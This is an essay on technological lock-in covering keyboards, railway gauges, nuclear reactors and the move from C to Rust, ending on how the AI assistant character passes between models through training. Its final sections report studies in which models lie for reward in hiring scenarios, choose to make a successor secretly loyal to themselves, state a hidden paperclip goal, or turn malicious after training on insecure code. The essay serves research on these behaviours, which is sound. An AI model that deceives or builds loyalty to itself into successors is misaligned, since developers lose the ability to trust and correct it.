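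The two sides disagreed about who has to prove what. Liebowitz and Margolis wanted anyone alleging a market failure to identify a feasible improvement in a particular case. David argued that economists have no reason to presume that a market with increasing returns has produced a good outcome, so anyone who says it has should provide the evidence. The critics' standard is reasonable for judging a past contest but less useful for deciding how cautious to be about a new design, because the damage might be done before anyone could meet it. David thought governments should try to delay commitments that are hard to reverse and help people learn more before making them, rather than pick winners.

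The history of railway gauges supports parts of both arguments. According to Puffert, North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s. As long-distance traffic grew, railway companies merged or cooperated and soon converted to a common standard. This is what Liebowitz and Margolis would expect when the gains are large and the companies can organise a switch.

Elsewhere, conversion was slower or never happened. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge until 1892. Australia and Argentina still have three regional standards each, and Spain has kept a different gauge from France because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Wherever railways agreed on one gauge, they chose one of the earliest, although many engineers today would prefer a broader one. Puffert blames most of this on a lack of foresight, since many early builders planned local lines and did not expect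 them to connect. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, that is mostly second-degree path dependence, though it has still been expensive.

An adapter can sometimes make conversion unnecessary. Thomas Edison's power stations supplied direct current, while rival systems used alternating current. David notes that Edison did not expect anyone to invent an economical converter that would let direct-current stations supply distant customers through an alternating-current network. Such a device lets people adopt a new system without scrapping the old one all at once.

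### Lock-in in the laboratory

An experiment avoids the arguments over which option was better in historical cases, because the researchers decide which one is better. According to Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan put 80 participants into groups of four and had them choose between two trading platforms over 15 rounds. Each group had two kinds of participant, like buyers and sellers, who earned more when more of the other kind chose the same platform. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five rounds.

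Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a passage from Hossain and Morgan's paper reporting that no group got stuck on the worse platform in 60 contests between a better and a worse one. The better platform had 90 percent of the market after four rounds, even when it arrived second and charged a higher fee. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in existed mostly "in the minds of theorists". Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, again found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when quality was the main difference.

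The economist Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment had not tested Arthur's theory, because participants did not arrive in random order and the benefits of adoption did not accumulate. The payoff depended only on what the four participants did in the current round. A platform that had been popular for five rounds had no added benefit in the sixth, so the group had no growing advantage to overcome.

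Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment and at first got much the same result, with the better platform's share staying above 80 percent once the groups had settled. They then raised one payoff from 13 points to 24, the amount a participant earned as the only seller on the worse platform when both buyers were there. This did not change anyone's best response to the others' choices, so it should have made no difference to rational players. Yet in one version of the game, the better platform's share was below 30 percent for the last ten rounds.

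Heggedal and Helland attribute this to people's tendency to return to whatever had paid well before. They also found that groups were less likely to agree on the better platform if they had started with only the worse one, contrary to Hossain and Morgan's result. So small groups can escape a bad start, but not reliably, even when they know all the payoffs and can move in any round. Firms choosing an AI system know far less about what they will get, and moving costs them more. Kopczewski, Krawczyk and Kusztelak (2013), in *Enforced compatibility and control of switching costs in markets with network externalities*, found that making products compatible and switching cheaper in a simulated market reduced lock-in among individual buyers but did not change how sellers set their prices.

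### Four questions for any claim of lock-in

Anyone who claims that a technology is locked in should be able to say whether a better option was available, whether people knew it was better, who could have profited from a switch, and who was worse off for staying.

It can be hard to show that a better option was available, because the alternative may never have received the same investment. Some economists suggested that electric cars might have beaten petrol cars if engineers had been improving them since 1900. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that nobody can know what engineers would have learned, so the claim can be neither proved nor refuted. A claim that some untried AI design would be safer than the chat assistant has the same weakness until someone builds and tests that design.

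Liebowitz and Margolis classified the lock-in in Cowan's model as third-degree, because his central planner might have avoided it by experimenting more than individuals would. By that reasoning, even when decision-makers don't know which option is better, failing to test an alternative can be a remediable error if the test is affordable and would have changed the decision.

Even a large, well-understood improvement may not happen if nobody can profit from it. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites research by Scott, who found that modern wagons and equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But many of the wagons belonged to the coal mines, and the railways had to carry them at fixed rates or pay their owners high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of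 the old wagons were gone. Scott estimated the return to society at about 24 percent, but the railways' own return was too low to justify the expense. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Puffert thinks this may be a genuine third-degree case, depending on what it would have cost to change the rules earlier.

The critics' argument from ownership is weakest when staying with a technology harms third parties. Liebowitz and Margolis mention that some people affected by a choice may be "not yet born" or unable to coordinate. Puffert gives the example of farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects but cannot, because chemicals drifting from neighbouring fields kill the insects. The neighbours have little reason to stop spraying, and it may cost too much to persuade them all.

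Suppose that each user of A gets 2 points more than they would from B, but that each use of A harms a stranger by 5 points. Each switch to B would then produce a net gain of 3 points. But B's owner would have to pay each user the equivalent of at least 2 points to switch, and could not recover the money later because the people who gain are not customers. Even an owner who understood this would have no reason to promote B. The seller of a safer AI system would be in the same position if the chat assistant's main dangers were to people who do not use it.

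## Two designs that spread before their safety was understood: power reactors and memory-unsafe code

A poor keyboard layout wastes typists' time, but a nuclear power accident or a security flaw in widely used software can harm people who had no say in the design. In both industries, a leading design spread before anyone knew how safe it was. Nuclear engineers dealt with the problems they later found by adding safety equipment to the existing reactor design. Software engineers are gradually replacing the programming languages that cause many of their worst security flaws, and Google has made rapid progress without rewriting all its old code.

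### How one type of reactor took over

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms, which releases heat and also neutrons that split more atoms. Most reactors have a moderator, which slows the neutrons so they split atoms more readily, and a coolant, which carries away the heat to make steam. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Other designs use heavy water, in which the hydrogen is a heavier isotope, or a graphite moderator with a gas coolant.

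Cowan, whose slot-machine model shows how people can give up on a good option too early, applied the idea to the history of these reactors. Engineers considered about 100 types plausible in 1955 but only about 12 in 1958, when they still had very little experience running any of them commercially. Cost estimates were too rough to settle the choice between types. A 1954 summary included estimates of 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity from one kind of light-water reactor and 1.03 cents for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor, with a warning that even this difference might be within the margin of uncertainty.

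Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had already chosen light water for submarines, before his studies of the other reactor types were complete. Light-water reactors suited submarines because they could be small for the power they produced. When the US government wanted a civilian power station quickly in the 1950s, Rickover could offer a design developed from work on a reactor for an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Westinghouse built the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

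By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, its main reactor suppliers, had completed or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. The US government subsidised reactors in the countries of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, but only types tested in the United States. France had hoped that Euratom would spread its own gas-cooled graphite reactor. According to Cowan, Europe's willingness to abandon that design reassured American utilities about light-water reactors, and their orders then reassured the Europeans.

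In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek nuclear station in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. By Cowan's count, US utilities ordered 13 nuclear plants between 1962 and 1965. Cowan concluded that light-water reactors were already entrenched by the time other reactor types were ready to compete.

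The two companies did what Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a promising technology to do. They subsidised the first users to recover the money later. But the subsidies show only that the companies expected light-water reactors to be profitable. They had little reason to ask whether another reactor would have been safer for people living nearby.

Orders from utilities then rose quickly, to 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them far larger than any in operation. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had been running for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed for 926. Manufacturers had been scaling up coal-fired stations in the same way and assumed that it would work for reactors too.

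### Why losing the water is dangerous

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the split atoms are radioactive. This decay heat is about 6 percent of full power at first, which in a large reactor is enough to melt the fuel unless something removes the heat.

The water in a light-water reactor is hot and under high pressure, so if a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and escapes. The fuel is packed tightly and produces far more heat per litre than the core of a gas-cooled graphite reactor. This high power density suited submarines, but it also makes the fuel heat up quickly once the water is gone. A graphite reactor gives operators more time to respond because its bulky core can absorb a lot of heat and its gas coolant cannot boil away. Some of the gas remains even after a leak.

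Light-water reactors also hold the whole core in one thick steel pressure vessel. If the vessel split open, emergency cooling water would drain out. Canada's heavy-water reactors instead pass the coolant through hundreds of separate pressure tubes, so the failure of one tube affects only a small part of the core.

### What engineers learned after the orders

The AEC at first relied on the containment building, a strong, sealed structure around the reactor, to hold in any radioactive material that escaped the core. Emergency cooling was an extra precaution, and some older plants had almost none. But the new reactors produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In 1966 the AEC's safety advisers warned that molten fuel might melt through the containment floor.

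The AEC set up a task force of twelve people, six of them from industry. In October 1967, near the peak of the boom in reactor orders, it reported that containment might fail if the core melted. The public's safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a full-sized reactor. The AEC then published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its findings (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

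In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core 9 inches long. A real core is 144 inches long. They heated the model with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. To their surprise, steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model had one cooling loop while commercial reactors had two to four, so the same thing might not have happened in a real accident. But the methods engineers used to judge whether real reactors were safe had failed to predict the result.

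Other tests, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, raised doubts about the metal tubes around the fuel. Manufacturers thought the tubes would hold below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but the researchers found that the metal became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950. If the tubes shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water could not cool.

The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet while it worked out what to do. Only 11 nuclear plants were operating in the United States, but more than 50 projects with applications under review were already committed to a design whose main safety system was in doubt. Several regions were also short of electricity. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules, including a temperature limit of 2,300 degrees for the metal around the fuel. The rules would require some plants to run at lower power, with an estimated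 cut of 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida. They gave owners of the oldest plants until July 1974 to improve their emergency cooling.

The AEC could have learned more before the boom, or at least during it. Its advisers and regulatory staff had both asked for a study of reactors that could survive a meltdown without emergency cooling, but Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, ignored the requests. Annual spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Widespread adoption had become an argument against paying for the tests, as government budget officials asked why the AEC needed more money to study reactors it was already licensing as safe.

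The AEC did want to develop another type of reactor, the fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. It wanted to secure the country's energy supply, and wasn't acting out of concern that the existing reactor might be unsafe. Shaw funded some of the breeder work by cutting light-water research.

### Fixing the reactor they had

Public hearings on the interim rules ran from 1972 to 1973 and filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that nobody had adequately established whether the rules were strict enough. The AEC then tightened them and greatly expanded its research. Kouts wrote in *Nuclear Power* that this research had shown the tightened rules to be cautious. He was head of nuclear energy at Brookhaven National Laboratory and so hardly neutral, but he also thought that some plants in operation or under construction were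 still not safe enough.

In March 1979 about half of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC, there was no major release of dangerous radiation. The accident began with a small leak through a valve, whereas years of argument about reactor safety had centred on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe.

Regulators responded by requiring about 180 changes to operating plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) cites an estimate that these changes reduced the likelihood of an accident by a factor of six in pressurized-water reactors and a factor of three in boiling-water reactors. Such estimates depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions, but they suggest that a design can become much safer after it has spread.

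Retrofitting can be dangerous because a new part can interact badly with the rest of the plant. Engineers added supports to stop pipes shaking in an earthquake, but critics complained that the supports held the pipes too rigidly to expand when hot. A sudden flood of cold water from emergency cooling could also crack a reactor's pressure vessel, because years of neutron bombardment make its steel brittle. The risk is greatest if the vessel is still under high pressure, as it may be after a small leak. Designers had known about the stress from cold water, but they discovered only later how brittle some older vessels had become. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that up to 20 operating reactors would have vessels of only marginal toughness after a comparatively short time in service.

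By the early 1990s, designers had found simpler ways to cool a light-water reactor in an emergency, using gravity and the natural circulation of water instead of pumps. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) compared ten advanced reactors, seven of which used light water. American utilities had also drawn up requirements for their next light-water reactors, including that the design should need no prototype. This requirement is a sensible way to avoid unexpected expenses, but only a familiar type of reactor can easily meet it.

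### Was light water the wrong choice?

Cowan thought light water was probably inferior but did not claim the evidence proved it. He defined the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had taken over the market, which nobody can observe for the types that lost. Heavy-water reactors had run for a larger share of the time than light-water ones, but his figures did not adjust for differences in regulation. The gap also narrowed when he compared national averages, because light-water reactors had done extremely well in Belgium and Sweden.

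Britain chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over light water in 1965, but the first station it ordered, Dungeness B, did not supply electricity until 1983. Cowan notes that advanced gas-cooled reactors have been among the most reliable since the mid-1980s, so perhaps they needed more time and practice, as light water had received from the Navy. But Britain gave them far more of both than most losing technologies get, and after such a slow start it is hard to argue that countries that chose light water missed a good opportunity.

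The safety record doesn't clearly show that light water was a bad choice either. Kouts could cite many hundreds of reactor-years of commercial operation in which no accident had injured anyone. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a graphite-moderated reactor with separate pressure tubes, so these features alone do not make a reactor safe. But three light-water reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011 and released large amounts of radioactive material after a tsunami cut off power to their cooling systems. The AEC's advisers had worried about loss of cooling in 1966.

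The history is therefore good evidence that an early lead can decide which technology survives, but much weaker evidence that the worse technology won. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the original choice looks like second-degree path dependence at worst, since nobody in the 1950s could have known which reactor would prove safest. Licensing dozens of large reactors before running affordable safety tests was more plausibly a remediable error. People inside the AEC asked for more research at the time, and the results led to rule changes when they finally arrived.

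### Programs that write in the wrong place

Programmers face a comparable problem with C, a language from the early 1970s, and its descendant C++. Both give programmers direct control over a computer's memory, which makes programs fast but allows dangerous mistakes. If a program sets aside space for ten characters and then copies in twelve, C does not check the length, and the last two overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. That might be the address of the computer's next instruction, in which case an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can take control of the machine. Programs can also go wrong by using memory after releasing it for another purpose.

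A memory-safe language prevents such errors or stops the program when one occurs. Java, for example, checks every access and reclaims memory automatically, but this takes some control away from the programmer, so Java is a poor substitute for C in the core of an operating system. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, does many of its checks before the program runs and gives programmers control similar to that of C and C++.

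C spread before strangers could reach most computers over a network, when a memory error was usually just a nuisance. Programmers have known about the danger for decades, since the Morris worm used a memory error to break into thousands of machines in 1988. Android's *Memory safety* reported that memory errors had consistently been the largest source of security vulnerabilities in Android since its first release. Microsoft has attributed about 70 percent of its own vulnerabilities to memory errors, and Google's Chrome team found the same share among the browser's serious vulnerabilities.

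In 2021, Google announced that developers could use Rust, a memory-safe language, in the Android operating system. The US National Security Agency advised organisations in 2022 to move to memory-safe languages where they could, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made a similar appeal in 2024. The US government's cybersecurity agency and the FBI then urged makers of critical software to publish, by the start of 2026, a plan for dealing with memory errors, but none of these measures banned C.

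### Why Google did not have to rewrite everything

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. In 2019 their share had been above the usual 70 percent. By 2025 Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the platform, but large amounts of the older code remained.

This worked because old code tends to become safer as people find and fix its flaws, while new code brings new ones. Suppose a system has 1,000 undiscovered memory errors, engineers fix a quarter of them each year, and new code adds 250, so the total stays the same. If programmers then write all new code in a language that prevents these errors, the number left after *n* years is 1,000 × 0.75ⁿ, or 750 after one year, 316 after four and 133 after seven, even if nobody translates the old code. These numbers are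 invented, and Google still writes C++, but the example shows why changing only the new code can have a large effect within a few years.

Rust and C++ code can also call each other within the same program, so a team can replace one component without changing the code around it. This compatibility serves the same purpose as the converter that connected Edison's direct-current stations to an alternating-current network. The Chrome project has used Rust to replace the code that reads PNG images and web fonts, which often come from untrusted websites.

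Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines. It puts the historical rate for its C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million. One case is a small sample, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if Google had found six, the rate would be more than 800 times lower than for C and C++. The error was in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust allows some operations that its compiler cannot check. Such sections make up about 4 percent of the Rust code. Google fixed the error before release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

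Rust also saved developers time. Google reversed medium and large changes about a quarter as often when they were in Rust, and reviews took about 25 percent less time than for C++. Teams could choose which jobs to do in Rust, so the comparison was not a randomised experiment, but many of the same engineers worked in both languages. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about profit applies well here, because Google had a commercial reason to switch even if it ignored the benefit to everyone else. A company would not have had the same reason to choose a reactor that was safer for its neighbours but more expensive to build.

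Switching to a memory-safe language removes one large class of flaws but not mistakes in a program's logic, so it does not make software secure by itself. Android's updates for November 2026 fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities, the most severe of which let an attacker run code on a device without the user doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

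### Why one was easier to replace

| | US power reactors | Android code |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the unit replaced | A whole reactor, built over several years to run for decades | One component, such as an image reader |
| Visibility of failures | Serious accidents are too rare to compare designs | Errors are frequent enough to count |
| Number of decision-makers | Manufacturers, utilities and regulators all had to agree | Google could decide for its own code |
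| Working alternative | Other reactors worked abroad but lacked a US track record | Rust worked alongside the existing code |

The size of the unit matters most when demand stops growing. An electricity grid can take power from any type of reactor, so utilities could in principle have kept their light-water plants and ordered a different type next time. But as of 1984, every US nuclear plant in operation or under active construction had been ordered in 1974 or earlier. By the time of Three Mile Island, there was almost no new construction where utilities could try another type. Android's developers, by contrast, write new code every day. A change to AI systems that applied only to new software would depend on how much new software people were still writing.

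When failures are rare, it is hard to tell which design is safer. Suppose one type of reactor melts down once in 1,000 reactor-years on average and another once in 10,000. After 500 reactor-years, the more dangerous type has a 61 percent chance of having had no meltdowns, against 95 percent for the safer one. Nuclear regulators therefore had to rely on calculations and small experiments, which the industry could dispute. By contrast, Google could count memory errors every year and see whether the new language was reducing them. Some failures of chat assistants, such as wrong answers, are also frequent enough to count, but the risk of a rare catastrophe would be as hard to measure as the risk of a meltdown.

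Having fewer decision-makers makes a design easier to change only if one of them can act alone. The United States had two dominant reactor manufacturers and one federal regulator, far fewer than the world's millions of programmers. But a utility could not buy a reactor unless a manufacturer would sell it and the regulator would license it, and manufacturers would not develop one without a promised buyer. Google controlled a large body of code and could change it without waiting for the rest of the industry. Phone and chip makers that add their own C code to Android have to decide for themselves whether to change that code.

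Canada's heavy-water reactors show that a working alternative may not be enough to displace an established design. An American utility that wanted one in the 1970s would have had to take an unfamiliar design through a licensing process built around light-water reactors. Google, by contrast, could try Rust in one small part of Android and keep the old code if the trial failed. Operating system developers had known for many years before Rust that C was dangerous, but they had no language that both prevented memory errors and gave them the control they needed. The lack of a good replacement delayed them at least as much as the difficulty of switching did.

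## How the assistant character passes into later models through training

A character that developers chose for one AI model may turn up again in later models, including those from other companies, even though developers can train each new model from scratch. New models learn from text, and the web now holds a great deal of text by and about chat assistants. In Android, by contrast, Google reduced memory errors because new code did not have to repeat the faults of the old code.

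### From one assistant to the next

After a company releases an assistant, users post its replies online, and journalists, researchers and novelists write about it. Developers then pretrain new base models on that text. By the time they train those models to answer as an assistant, the models have already learned a good deal about how an assistant talks.

The pretraining text of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, according to *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a set of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong. The experimenters asked an OLMo 3 base model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. It identified itself as a GPT model, the family behind ChatGPT, in 25.6 percent of its answers, although OpenAI did not make it.

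They then trained it on 1,000 everyday questions with answers written by people, after removing any that mentioned AI. The GPT share rose to 45.5 percent. This was partly because the model named an AI system more often, but GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51 to 73 percent. Nothing in the new answers pointed to OpenAI, so learning to answer questions seems to have brought out an association the model already had.

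The assistant character probably began passing into later models before ChatGPT. A comment on *Some models don't identify with their official name* mentions models trained on text from before 2022 that call themselves Siri or Alexa.

A model can learn to use another model's name without learning to give the same answers, though. The LessWrong experimenters also trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on Claude's answers until it called itself Claude 40 percent of the time. Claude had hedged about Taiwan, but the Alibaba model still described it as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject.

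Refusing harmful requests is closer to what people mean by character. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests, while chat models refused 90 percent. Both refused 3 percent of harmless requests. In two of the models, chat training strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had. The evidence from LLaMA 1, which Meta pretrained on text from before ChatGPT, suggested that chat training did not just strengthen an existing mechanism.

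That looks like a result of the loop, but there is another explanation in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*. The test prompt introduced a polite and helpful assistant, and a model could have learned from ordinary text that human assistants often refuse harmful instructions. According to the same comments, Alibaba used one generation of its Qwen models to write and filter some of the pretraining text for the next, so the loop can run inside a company without going through the web.

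### A character with gaps

The first modern assistants had no real predecessors to learn from. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that this left the character badly underspecified. Anthropic's 14 invented conversations showed an assistant being polite and useful, but gave little indication of what it wanted or how it would react to being switched off. When a model continues a real person's writing, the text comes from someone whose views and habits fit together. There was no such person behind the assistant, so a model had to fill in the rest from whatever it knew, including science fiction.

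After ChatGPT came out, its replies and the commentary on them supplied some of the assistant character's missing details, and later models learned from this text. On this account, a few ad hoc choices made in 2021 and 2022 could still be influencing assistants today, which would be a clear case of path dependence. nostalgebraist also worried that writing about treacherous AI would supply some of the missing details.

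Novelists also leave most things about their characters unsaid, and models can still continue novels. The assistant character leaves more for the model to fill in, because users ask it about almost anything, including itself.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the persona selection model, the broader theory that post-training refines one of the characters a model can already simulate. Those characters include real people, fictional robots and earlier chatbots. According to the theory, the traits of the selected character explain much of what the assistant does.

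A strict version of the theory treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | character)

The first term on the right is how plausible the character was after pretraining. The second is how likely that character would be to give the answers in the training examples. Suppose a careful assistant starts out 99 times as plausible as a malicious one, and developers then train the model on code with hidden security holes. If the malicious character is ten times as likely as the careful one to write each example, three examples move the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the careful character to about 10 to 1 against it.

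This would explain why some models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, this wider change does not occur. Either character might comply with such a request, so the examples no longer favour the malicious one.

This kind of explanation is easy to fit after the fact. If the insecure code had had no wider effect, one could have said that most such code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones. It is harder to explain away the result that a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century.

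Researchers have also found supporting evidence inside models. Some patterns of internal activity represent traits in human characters, and strengthening the one for sarcasm makes the assistant sarcastic too. The "Assistant Axis", a pattern that separates assistant-like characters from others, exists before post-training. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of the patterns examined were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

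Several kinds of text seem to contribute to the character. Claude has written about "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why humans crave sugar, wording that must come from text by people. When researchers began one of Claude's answers with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, Claude gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Patterns inside the model related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active during conversations. Only this last finding is evidence that earlier assistants shape later ones.

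In a shorter summary of the theory, Marks and colleagues say they are less confident about whether post-training also gives a model goals that do not belong to any character, and whether the theory will fit less well as post-training grows.

One of their tests bears on the first point. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user turn in which a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's text with "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88 percent of the time and with "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model was typically close to even. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's lines as well as the assistant's. On the second point, companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory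 was no less useful afterward, though they did not measure this.

### Changing the text on purpose

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of pretraining directly. The team trained four small models, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI. One model received ordinary web text. For another, the team removed documents that appeared to be about AI, roughly 9 percent of the total. The other two received ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

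The team then gave the models 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. Some questions came from articles, and the invented documents described similar situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The base models chose the harmful option at these rates:

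| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the harmful option half the time. The results for ordinary text and the bad stories are close to that, so they are weak evidence that web text inclines models to misbehave. The results for the good stories are much more convincing, especially since they carried over to the textbook questions.

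A difference remained after all four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the harmful option for 9 percent of the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

Post-training did not simply preserve what pretraining had taught, either. The model trained on bad stories ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily when the model has seen many examples of it, but they do not have a clear explanation. Because of the cost, they trained each model only once, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

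### Shorter routes

The character can also reach a new model without passing through the web, most directly when developers train it on an earlier model's answers. In the LessWrong experiments, OLMo 3 called itself Claude in 52.8 percent of replies after training on 1,000 everyday answers from Claude Sonnet 4, even though all mention of AI companies and models had been removed. After training on answers written by people, the share was 2.8 percent. Rewriting Claude's answers in caveman-style broken English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three other models, so the effect seems to depend mostly on style.

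Developers also reuse stored training data. Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on about 2 million conversations assembled for OLMo 3, then on 270,000 pairs of answers marked as better or worse. Much of the safety material came from three datasets published in 2024. Reusing such data saves a small team a lot of work but also passes on earlier developers' ideas of what a good answer is.

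Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe an unusually determined attempt to avoid passing on the assistant character in *Introducing talkie*. They pretrained a model on English text from before 1931 and wanted to turn it into a conversation partner without giving it modern ideas about how a chat assistant should behave. They took examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of existing chat data.

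But they still needed a judge for talkie's answers during training, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another Claude model supplied the other side of talkie's practice conversations. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie came out of this stage "speaking in listicles". It had learned these habits from a modern assistant, having had hardly any modern text to learn them from. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own historical models as judges in future.

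This route is likely to matter more as more developers use existing models to write data, grade answers and test new systems. People can have a similar influence, since users may give higher ratings to the manner they are used to, and staff who have spent years refining one character may judge the next by the same standard. Both effects are plausible but harder to measure than mentions of ChatGPT in a body of text.

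### How alike are different companies' assistants?

If the loop were strong, assistants from different companies should resemble one another. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, had claimed in Chinese to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The confused models' answers differed a good deal overall, so Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to errors rather than copying. The differences make it unlikely that one model was a relabelled version of another, but they don't rule out that a company trained its model partly on a competitor's answers.

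A later and larger survey, *who do llms self identify as*, covered 190 finished models. About 60 percent gave a wrong name for themselves at least once, most often ChatGPT or Claude. But the survey was designed to collect 320 answers to basic identity questions from each model, and the median model was wrong in fewer than 1 percent of them. Post-training usually corrects the name, even though other assistants appear often in the pretraining text.

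A model's behaviour is a better test of its similarity to Claude than the name it gives itself. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* compares seven models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi had at first called itself Claude in four of ten answers. Its answers to personality questionnaires were statistically indistinguishable from Claude's on seven of eight measures. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, matched Claude almost as well.

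The experimenters also gave the models five situations in which lying would earn a reward. In one, a hiring manager would only accept candidates who claimed to have finished a task. With no background instructions, Claude, Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never lied. GLM lied in more than 60 percent of trials, Meta's Llama in 74 percent and Google's Gemma in 87 percent. So models that described themselves in much the same way could behave very differently.

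Telling GLM that it was Claude reduced its lying to 22 percent, but telling it that it was ChatGPT or a helpful assistant had a similar effect. GLM seems to have learned a general assistant character that a line of text can bring out. Companies could have arrived at similar characters independently because they want to sell similar products, so similarity alone cannot show that the character passed from earlier models to later ones through training.

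### Could a developer break the loop?

A researcher who posts as evhub, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, doubted that writing about AI's dangers has much effect on finished models, because post-training is so much stronger. The formula above suggests how this could be true. Suppose a new character starts out 1,000 times less plausible than the familiar assistant, and the new character is twice as likely as the assistant to produce each training example. After about ten examples, the two are equally plausible. If assistant text spreads until the new character starts out a million times less plausible, reaching that point takes about twenty examples.

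On this reasoning, the character becomes harder to replace as assistant text accumulates, but the difficulty grows slowly. In Arthur's model, by contrast, each adoption raises the subsidy needed to revive the trailing technology by the same amount. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong.

Post-training also cannot distinguish between two characters that would give the same answers to every training example, however many examples there are, so pretraining determines which one the model ends up with. Inherited traits are therefore most likely to survive in situations that developers did not think to include in post-training. This may be why the differences persisted in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Their post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material,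 while their test questions were about deception and seeking power.

Developers who know what they want to change can change it with little extra training. Tice and colleagues took a model already trained on 550 billion tokens and trained it on one billion more, half of them from the good stories. After post-training, it chose the harmful option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model trained on such stories throughout. The added stories lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

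A company can add such text without having to persuade competitors or customers, just as Google could introduce Rust into its own code. The loop is therefore a weak cause of lock-in for any trait that a developer has noticed and wants to change.

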